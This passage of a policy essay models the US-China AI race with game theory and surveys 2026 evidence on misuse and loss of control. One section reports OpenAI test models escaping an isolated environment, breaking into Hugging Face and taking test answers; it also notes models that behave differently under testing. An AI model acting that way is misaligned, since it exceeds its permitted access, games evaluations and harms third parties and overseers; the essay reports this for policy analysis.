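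OpenAI provided a second measurement by publishing the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training in problem-solving and behavior. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Two broader indices of capability show no such acceleration. Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

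Skeptics think both measurements may show one-off jumps. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so *gw's Shortform* (2026) interprets the sudden fall in loss as the gains from two years of ordinary research arriving at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, makes a similar point about Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's doubling might be the same improvement arriving later, with little help from AI systems doing research. A one-off jump still brings AGI closer, but it gives no reason to expect the pace to keep rising. These objections are plausible enough that a government could accept all the published data and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

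### Racing first and braking later

A government with c = 30 can get the best of both columns by racing while AGI is distant and holding back as it approaches. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, though they acknowledge that the chance of AGI arriving may grow as knowledge accumulates. If it grows and the rival holds back throughout, changing pace partway can be the best plan.

When the chance of AGI arriving in the coming round is 10%, racing for that round is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 14 = 3.1. When the chance is 50%, it is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 14 = −4.5. The government should brake once the chance passes about 26%. If it is still racing when the chance reaches 50%, its expected loss for that round is larger than its expected gain from an early round.

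The plan therefore assumes that a warning will come early enough for officials to notice that the danger is near, agree about it, and get developers to slow down before AGI arrives. Racing also shortens the warning. A sign that would have given officials a year's warning at the old pace gives them six months if development runs twice as fast, unless they also learn to read the signs faster.

One argument for waiting comes from Hassabis, who told the Wall Street Journal that laws written before anyone understands a technology are almost bound to be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none, 澎湃新闻 reported. Bad early rules do real harm, but by his own forecast, governments have two to three years to understand the technology, write the rules and enforce them.

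Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more definite plan for companies. Each would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Still, if companies agree on a limit in advance, they don't have to argue later about whether it is time to slow down.

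Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard that argument can be. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, though less than twofold. In a confidential version of the report, it called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this sixteen weeks after July 15. If research was moving at double speed, those weeks contained about thirty-two weeks of progress at the old pace. A government watching a foreign rival would have much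 less to go on than Anthropic, which had the data, a threshold it had written itself and outside evaluators.

FAS borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to describe the general problem that capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to gather. Rules that come too early may be weak or misdirected, while late ones may leave societies exposed to harm they cannot reverse. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Slowing down later is more realistic for misuse, which is likely to worsen gradually, than for loss of control, which may come suddenly.

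## What happens when two governments hold different beliefs

Washington and Beijing almost certainly see the danger differently, but the published models don't cover this. The three cases below extend the model of Abraham and colleagues by giving each government its own beliefs. They are calculations with invented numbers, and no published paper has tested them. They keep the model's other assumptions, including that one country racing is enough to cause the full expected loss from catastrophe, c.

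With G, the gain from racing alone, still at 16, the four possible outcomes are worth this much to a government whose c is 30 and to one whose c is 10:

| Outcome for the government | c = 30 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 46 | 66 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 14 | 34 |
| Both race | 30 | 50 |

### One government fears catastrophe more than the other

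Suppose a fearful government with a c of 30 faces a bolder one with a c of 10. The bolder government races whatever its rival does, since it gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival holds back and 50 instead of 34 if the rival races. The fearful government would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, because racing alone would bring it 46 instead of 60. But it can work out that the bolder government will race, in which case it gets 14 for holding back and 30 for racing, so it races too. By their own estimates, the fearful government ends up with 30 and the bolder one with 50, when each would have had 60 if neither had raced.

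Both governments will race if even one has a c below 16. The other will follow however frightened it is, because in this model, racing against a rival that is racing is always better by 16 than not racing.

Better knowledge of each other would not stop the two governments from racing. The fearful government races because it has understood its rival correctly. If it mistakenly thought the rival shared its fear, it would hold back and get 14. The bolder government would change course only if it changed its mind about the danger itself. Learning how frightened its rival was would not be enough, because it prefers to race against a rival that holds back.

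Several kinds of disagreement can produce these two numbers. Both governments might put the damage from a catastrophe at 300, but one puts the chance at 10% and the other at about 3%. They might agree on 10% but disagree about whether the damage would be 300 or 100. Or they might agree on both, while the bolder government expects the harm to come about 23 years after the prize and discounts it at 5% a year. Arguing about probabilities would not sway a government that is bolder because it expects the harm later.

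A trade concession could help even if the two governments still disagreed. The bolder government gains only 6 by breaking a mutual pause, while the fearful one loses 30 if the pause turns into a mutual race. If the fearful government offered a concession worth 7 on condition that its rival held back, the rival would get 67 for holding back and 66 for racing alone. The fearful government would keep 53, much more than the 30 it would get in a mutual race. This would create an assurance game, so each government would still have to trust the other to hold back.

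### The governments expect AGI at different dates

Suppose both governments accept a c of 30, and racing alone earns 5 more per round than restraint until AGI arrives. One government expects AGI in two rounds on average, and the other in ten.

As in the repeated game, the government with the short timeline prefers to hold back if its rival does. The government with the long timeline races, because its extra returns over nine rounds total 45, more than the 14 it expects to lose at the end. Once it races, the government with the short timeline is 16 better off at the end if it races too, so it does unless it would lose more than 16 by racing before then.

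These governments agree completely about how bad a catastrophe would be. The race begins because one of them, the government that thinks AGI is further away, expects to benefit for years before the danger arrives. With the other set of numbers from the repeated game, where c is 10 and restraint earns 5 more per round, the government with the shorter timeline would start the race instead. An intelligence service that knew only a rival's timeline therefore could not tell whether the rival was likely to race.

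Whether the governments race depends more on when they expect AGI than on how far apart their dates are. With c at 30, a government switches from restraint to racing when it expects AGI to be more than about 3.8 rounds away. If a round is a year, two governments that expect AGI in two and three years can both hold back, while two that expect it in five and ten years both race. If one expects it in three years and the other in five, the disagreement is enough to break a pause that both would have kept if they had agreed on three.

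This race is easier to prevent than one caused by different costs. The government with the longer timeline gets its payoff of 45 only if its rival holds back for nine rounds. Under a grim trigger, where any breach sets off a permanent race, both governments hold back even though they expect catastrophe at different dates.

That threat would not stop the long-timeline government from breaking the pause if mutual racing earned over 3 more per round than mutual restraint. Racing could earn that much more if faster AI development made both economies grow faster, whoever was ahead.

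### Both governments are frightened, but neither is sure of the other

In the third case, both governments have a c of 30 and expect AGI at the same time, but each doubts that the other is as frightened as it is.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 14 = 32.4, while racing is worth 0.4 × 46 + 0.6 × 30 = 36.4. Both governments race and get 30, although each would have held back if it had known what the other wanted.

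As before, a government does better by holding back only if its trust exceeds G/c, which here is 16/30, or about 53%. At 60% trust, holding back is worth 41.6 and racing 39.6. Each government's mistake is fairly small, since it would have held back if it had been 14 percentage points more confident. Unlike the bolder government in the first case, these two could end the race by learning the truth about each other.

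In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how trust affects a longer contest between two firms. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm would prefer to stop if its rival also stopped, but the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

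The arithmetic above has no equivalent of the high-trust range because each government chooses only once, whereas a firm that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's contest can expect its rival to notice and respond. Their "crazy" firm does have an equivalent, a government with a c of 10, but that government is sane.

Fudenberg and Koh found that, at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make firms less willing to stop first. A firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may keep going until it has confirmation, and if both firms do this, neither stops first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

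### Doubts about doubts

A government that knows its rival is frightened may still race if it doubts that the rival trusts it enough to hold back. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival is frightened, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that a frightened rival would trust it enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, which is below the 53% threshold, so the government races. The rival may be making the same calculation, and may suspect that the government is too.

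In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how persistent such doubts can be, using what is now called the electronic mail game. In a version adapted to this case, a government that used to be bold has privately become frightened. Its computer sends the news to a rival that was frightened all along. The rival's computer automatically confirms receipt, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

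A rival that hears nothing assumes that nothing has changed, and races. A sender that gets no confirmation cannot tell whether its message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a reply could be lost only if the message had arrived. The sender puts the chance that its rival got the message at just under 50%. It would need 53% to hold back, so it races. The same reasoning applies to a rival that received the message but heard nothing after its own confirmation, and to every later step, so both governments race however many confirmations arrive.

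Rubinstein called the result paradoxical. Few officials would reason through dozens of steps, but the first few are realistic. A minister might well ask whether Beijing believed the message, or whether Beijing knows that Washington knows it did.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme reached a related result in 1993 with what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the stakes. If each government estimates c with a small error, any government whose estimate is below 16 races. A government whose estimate is just above 16 sees about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower and that the rival will race. With trust of 50%, restraint is worthwhile only if c is above 32, so this government races too. The same reasoning then leads a government with a slightly higher estimate to race, and so on for estimates up to 32.

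Two governments that both estimate c at about 30 therefore race. If 30 were common knowledge, meaning that both knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on, they could hold back. Private doubt doubles the value of c needed for restraint, from 16 to 32. Above 32, doubt no longer forces a race in this game or in the electronic mail game, though both governments could still race.

### The most reckless player

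A bold government can also lead a cautious one to relax its precautions when each is choosing how careful to be, not just whether to race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, modeled players who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win the contest that follows, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest player's choice determines whether that happens, so a player that is stricter than its rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match its rival's.

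As a result, all players end up equally reckless, and the one that values winning most determines how strict they can be. Suppose the contest is moderately decisive, so that a technology 10% stronger than its rival wins 57% of the time. Under Polborn's formula, two players who value winning at 1% of what they would lose in a catastrophe accept a 0.7% chance of catastrophe. If one of them values winning at 10% of that loss instead, the chance rises to 6.7%. If the contest is so decisive that a 10% stronger technology wins 95% of the time, the same change raises the chance from 7% to 42%.

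These figures describe the safest stable outcome. Maximum recklessness is also always stable, for the same reason that mutual racing is. A player that tightens its restrictions alone becomes weaker but no safer.

Polborn's players disagree about the value of winning, but the formula can be adapted to governments that disagree about the risk. Suppose both governments value winning 10% as much as avoiding a catastrophe, but one thinks each loosening is half as dangerous as the other does. The optimist determines the level of loosening. In the moderately decisive contest, the optimist thinks it is accepting a 6.7% risk, while its rival accepts what it thinks is a 13.3% risk.

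Polborn found that a race is most dangerous with two players, as long as no player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With more players, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. But this comparison assumes that the most reckless player is equally reckless whatever the size of the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone even more reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reports the opposite result for AI firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, where more competitors meant more speed and more risk. So it is unclear whether a third government would make the race between the first two more or less dangerous.

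### When a frightened government holds back alone

All three cases assume that one racing country is as dangerous as two. If a second racer adds to the danger, a frightened government may do better by holding back alone. In the comments under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's writer describes one way this could happen. If an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe even after its maker had lost the race, each additional builder would add to the risk. If the chance of losing control were high enough, not building would then be the best choice whatever the rival did.

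Polborn describes a possible historical example. In 1942, physicists in both the American and German nuclear programs worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk. He later settled on a limit of three chances in a million, and the work continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy". In Germany, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by this, and Polborn thinks the worry contributed to the decision not to pursue a bomb. Historians usually give more weight to the program's cost and the years it would have taken.

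In Roussel and colleagues' model, an evenly matched state pauses alone once its K, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, exceeds about 8.9.

Suppose a bold state has a K of 1. If its fearful rival has a K of 5, both race, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. If the rival has a K of 12, it pauses while the bold state keeps racing. The rival's extreme fear ends the mutual race, but most of the danger remains because the bold state will probably win.

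Fear can also spread in this model. Suppose each state has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of K. States with estimates below 1.6 race whatever the other does, which makes states with slightly higher estimates more likely to race. Likewise, states with estimates above 8.9 always pause, which makes those with slightly lower estimates more likely to pause. With the same numbers, the two effects meet at a K of about 2.9, so two states with K = 5 would pause even though neither could be certain that the other would. Small doubts about K therefore favor restraint when the danger is large enough and everyone knows that a sufficiently frightened state would pause even if the other raced.

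A state that is well ahead has more reason to try slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and in one equilibrium the leader pauses while its rival catches up. The follower adds no danger until it draws level, when it too has reason to slow down.

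Both firms in this model know how dangerous the technology is. If the follower instead thought the danger was low, it would have no reason to slow down once it caught up. A fearful leader that paused would then gain only the time the follower needed to catch up.

A follower could need more time to catch a paused leader than the number of months it is behind. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause. The leader's pause alone achieves nearly all of the risk reduction of a joint pause, but the leader loses its lead. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as estimates, but in the model a pause can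 be useful even if the rival never joins it.

### The belief that one's own AI is safer

In Tan's model of the last weeks before deployment, fear of catastrophe gives a government a reason to race if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The same belief can break a mutual pause much earlier, when both countries could still hold back.

Suppose the harm depends on whose AI arrives first. A government thinks its AI would be safe if developed slowly but would cause expected harm of 30 if rushed. The chances of coming first are the same as before. The middle column shows what each outcome is worth if the rival's AI is as dangerous as the government's own. The right-hand column adds 40 to the expected harm from the rival's AI, whether or not the rival rushes.

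| Outcome for the government | Both countries' AI equally dangerous | Rival's AI worse by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 40 |
| It races alone | 55 | 43 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 23 | −5 |
| Both race | 30 | 10 |

If a government thinks the two AIs are equally dangerous, it is in an assurance game and can keep a mutual pause. If it thinks its rival's AI is 40 points more dangerous, it races whatever the rival does. Racing gives it 43 rather than 40 if the rival pauses, and 10 rather than −5 if the rival races. Racing makes the rival's AI 20 percentage points less likely to arrive first, so every 10 points of extra danger from that AI add 2 points to the gain from racing. In this example, the mutual pause fails once the government thinks the extra danger exceeds 25 points.

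The government would race even if inspectors proved that its rival was holding back, because it fears what the rival would build, whether carefully or in a hurry. To end the race, a mutual pause would have to prevent both countries from building the dangerous system, not just slow them down.

Each government can sincerely believe that the other's AI would be worse than its own, although they cannot both be right. If each thinks the other's AI is worse by 40, both race and expect an outcome worth 10, even though each estimates that a mutual pause would have been worth 40. A more alarming forecast could then speed up the race if each government took it mainly as a warning about the other's AI.

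The belief may sometimes be correct. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, and finds that some domestic rules can then backfire. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a global catastrophe more likely. It slows the leader late in development, when the less careful follower can catch up and have a very capable system too. Requirements that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this problem.

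But Gan assumes in this scenario that the follower's safety research is weaker, and a government that assumes the same about its rival needs evidence. If it has that evidence, it also has a reason to help its rival make safer AI. In the example above, reducing the extra danger from 40 to 20 would make a mutual pause possible again, even if the rival's AI remained more dangerous.

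## Why visible misuse outweighs a catastrophe that is hard to estimate

So far, c has stood for the expected loss from any kind of catastrophe. But the kind matters, because a government can do a lot about misuse while it races, and much less about loss of control.

### Defenses against misuse and restraint against loss of control

A state can protect itself from misuse largely on its own. It can secure its software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare vaccines and keep the most capable models away from strangers. It can also try to stay ahead of attackers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in the Windows on Theory post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a side with much more intelligence can predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent does not know about. If intelligence grows with computing power, defenders with far more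 computing power than criminals should usually win.

Barak also expects AI to make software safer in the long run. When writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and a hospital that cannot afford a security team can have AI agents watch its network day and night. He is less sure about biological weapons. Open models keep improving, so he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for other defenses.

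These measures suit a government that wants to race. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) even presents them as a way to win. Accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI, so a country that handles them well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. But this works only for incidents a country can recover from, and Jackson mostly considers incidents well short of a national catastrophe.

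Leading the race does not protect a country from losing control of its own AI, since the leader has the most capable system to lose control of. The harm would also cross borders, so a careful country could suffer from another country's mistake. Technical safety research helps and can continue during a race, but racing leaves less time for it. Slowing down would allow more time, and it works best if both countries do it.

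Two governments can therefore expect the same total loss and still choose differently. Suppose each puts c at 30, but the first attributes 25 of this to misuse and 5 to loss of control, and the second does the reverse. Defenses prevent four fifths of the harm from misuse but add a loss of 1, so c falls to 11 for the first government and 27 for the second. If G, the gain from racing alone, is 16, the first government now races whatever the second does, and the second races in response. They end up with 49 and 33, whereas each would have had 60 if both had paused.

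The defenses are still worth having, because without them a mutual race would have left each government with 30. But they also remove one government's reason to stop, and an intelligence service that knew only that a rival was "worried about AI" could not tell which government it was dealing with.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Events have quickly tested the warnings about misuse. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, predicted that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyberdefense within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued patches at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably by late September. On November 3 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents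 (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were old, but AI agents searched for them faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. The agents also made enough noise to be easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

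Officials can act on visible misuse. An agency can count the incidents, and there is a list of remedies that organizations can apply without anyone slowing AI development.

Officials can also measure how quickly the capability is growing. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built as a test. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, even though AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

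AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. The test therefore does not show how the models would do against an alert security team, though it is better evidence of the difference between one generation of models and the next. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

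The same evidence shows two problems with defending and racing at once. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, Martin reported. Governments have to get through this period even if Barak may be right about the long run. Some of the attackers' tools also came from the race, because criminals can use the capable models that developers publish. Fear of misuse can therefore justify some restraint, though usually in releasing models rather than in building them.

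### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. It had reduced their usual refusals for the test and placed them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected this environment to the outside. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers.

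Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect its test with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

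The incident meets half the definition of loss of control. The models acted against their developer's wishes, but people could still stop them. OpenAI concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for that narrow goal. The breakout followed the route Brundage had warned of, but the models were either not capable enough or not motivated to resist being shut down.

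Many people also treated the incident as a cybersecurity problem. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and concluded that defenders need advanced models too. Axios quoted a prediction that attackers would soon use groups of AI agents in the same way. Both responses are reasonable, but they treat evidence about loss of control as evidence about misuse, for which the remedy is better security. A few American lawmakers interpreted the incident differently. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

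### How loss of control gets discounted

Officials can learn very little about how likely loss of control is from the fact that it has never happened at full scale. Even if the annual risk had stayed constant since OpenAI released ChatGPT, four years without a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 53%. The systems change every year, so officials can conclude even less from the record.

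Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Respondents asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace and colleagues asked other respondents for the probability of extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That should be less likely, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, but the median answer was 10%, so respondents evidently had no settled estimate.

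The respondents were no more consistent about dates. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues thought the two questions might describe nearly the same event, and could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. The survey dates from fall 2023, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think after the advances of 2026.

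In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, though such an audience is probably more worried than most people.

The choice of figure can decide which game a government thinks it is in. If a catastrophe would do damage of 300, as in an earlier example, and G is 16:

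| Estimate | Chance | c | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI's share of the risk by 2100 | 3% | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Researchers' median | 5% | 15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Researchers' median, asked about inability to control AI | 10% | 30 | Assurance game |
| Researchers' mean | 16.2% | 49 | Assurance game |

The researchers' median and mean come from the same answers. An official who trusts all the respondents equally and wants to calculate an expected loss should use the mean, because the median hardly reflects how worried the most worried half are. People usually quote the median because a few extreme answers cannot distort it.

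More surveys would probably not settle how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates from effectively zero, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99%, by Roman Yampolskiy. With estimates this far apart, an official can find a distinguished scientist who thinks the danger is negligible. The paper's survey found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps, one that thinks of AI as a tool people can control and one that thinks of it as an agent they cannot.

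Officials might still respond to a warning sign if experts agreed on one. Barak thinks an AI takeover is unlikely and expects to see signs if one is coming. He argues that current models misbehave in ways related to the task they were given, and do not secretly pursue a goal of their own. One AI could then monitor another, because the two would not conspire. Neither side has to change its mind because of the July incident. By Barak's standard, it was a serious failure but not a sign of a coming takeover, since the models were still trying to pass their test. For someone who shares Brundage's concern, it was a sign, because the models broke out to pass that test.

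No single agency is clearly responsible for loss of control, either. The NCSC handles cyberattacks, and health agencies handle epidemics. When OpenAI's models got out, OpenAI led the investigation, overseen by its own safety committee and helped by METR, Redwood Research (a safety research group) and the security company CrowdStrike. AISI studies and tests autonomous systems, but its job doesn't include ordering developers to stop. FAS recommends that governments build enough expertise to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' word. Until they do, few officials will have a budget or a career that depends on preventing loss of control.

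Finally, precautions have immediate drawbacks. After the incident, OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and Axios reported that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. OpenAI could justify the delay by pointing to the breach it had just had. A government that slows its developers to prevent a first catastrophe has no earlier catastrophe to point to, and it immediately loses growth and perhaps its lead. If it succeeds, its rival benefits as much as it does, and critics can say that the catastrophe would not have happened anyway.

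### Cooperation when the point of disaster is unknown

Even people who all believe a disaster is possible may fail to prevent it if they do not know what would set it off. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this with a laboratory experiment in their 2012 paper *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*. They put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

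Groups that knew the threshold nearly always avoided the disaster, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips with equal probability, cooperation collapsed.

The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose ten students would each contribute 15 chips, but one could save €5 by holding back five expensive chips. If the threshold is known to be 150, holding back triggers the disaster and costs that student €15.25. If the threshold is uncertain, holding back raises the chance of disaster by only five percentage points. The student's expected loss is then €1, less than the €5 saved, but the group's is €10. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

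In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds and found a dividing line. Groups almost always failed when the range was wide and often succeeded when it was narrow. With the payoffs above, a student at the top of the range gains by holding back an expensive chip only if the range is wider than about 16 chips. To make cooperation possible, scientists would need to locate a threshold closely, though not exactly.

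Two governments could face a similar choice. Suppose loss of control would do 160 units of harm to each of them and will occur at one of the next ten steps in AI capability, but nobody knows which, and each step seems equally likely. A government that gains 20 units from taking the next step expects 16 units of harm from it, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm to the two governments together is 32. If both knew that the disaster would come at the sixth step, neither would take that step for a gain of 20.

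In this example the danger grows as the safe steps run out. After two safe steps, the chance that the next is fatal has risen from one in ten to one in eight, and the expected loss has reached 20. A government that reasoned this way would have nothing to gain by continuing. But officials may instead conclude from the two safe steps that the warnings were exaggerated.

The experiment leaves out several things that make restraint harder for governments. The students all knew that a threshold existed, while LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether one exists for AI. A student who held back chips saved money but gained no power over the others, but a government that races may gain a great deal of power over its rival. Generous students could also make up for a selfish one, while a single racing country might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

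Cooperation is easier with only two players. In the example, each government bears half of the joint loss from its own step, whereas with ten governments it would bear a tenth. Two governments can also watch each other for years and respond. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how likely Washington and Beijing are to cooperate. It better supports the claim that research into where the danger begins could do more for cooperation than further argument about how bad it would be.

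### Is it reasonable to wait for evidence?

Discounting a danger with little evidence for it can be good policy. People can imagine any number of catastrophes, and a government that tried to prevent them all could do nothing else. Barak wants restrictions to address "specific measurable risks, rather than broad restrictions motivated by hypothetical risks". Broad restrictions could delay cures for diseases, and he worries especially that they would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. The drawbacks of restraint are also fairly certain, while its benefit depends on the probability of catastrophe, which experts put anywhere from zero to 99%.

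The usual reply is that a government can strengthen its defenses after underestimating a first wave of cyberattacks, but it cannot undo a permanent loss of control over its AI. FAS suggests that policymakers ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the outcome is "locked in", and whether they can get it sooner.

How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose a joint pause costs a government 5 and prevents a catastrophe that would cost it 300. The alternative is to keep going and stop if clear evidence appears. Ignoring the cost of stopping later, waiting is the better choice only if the government is sure enough that the evidence will come in time:

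| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | How sure it must be that evidence will come in time |
|---|---|
| 1% | Waiting is better regardless |
| 3% | 44% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 16.2% | 90% |

Given these costs, people who think the danger is below about 1.7% are right to wait, even though the catastrophe would be irreversible. For others, the choice depends largely on how early they expect a warning. The July incident supports both views. It was a warning that did limited damage and led OpenAI to tighten its controls. But the company running the models did not at first know what they had done, and a more capable system might leave less time to find out.

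Advocates of racing can also point to an irreversible loss: permanent domination by a rival. The loss of 5 assumes that both countries pause. If the rival keeps racing, a country that holds back loses 16 in the earlier example, and the danger remains. Precaution is therefore a good argument for a joint pause but a weak one for pausing alone. A government that doubts its rival will join has only the precautions that work without the rival's help, and most of those are defenses against misuse.

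## What American policymakers believe and say about the risk

The American government's main precautions in 2026 are defenses against misuse. Trump has adopted them while telling developers to stay ahead of China. Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead, but for different reasons. Each argument for racing depends on beliefs about when AGI will arrive, which danger matters and what China will do. Some of these arguments also benefit companies that profit from the race.

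### Biden's officials and the decisive advantage

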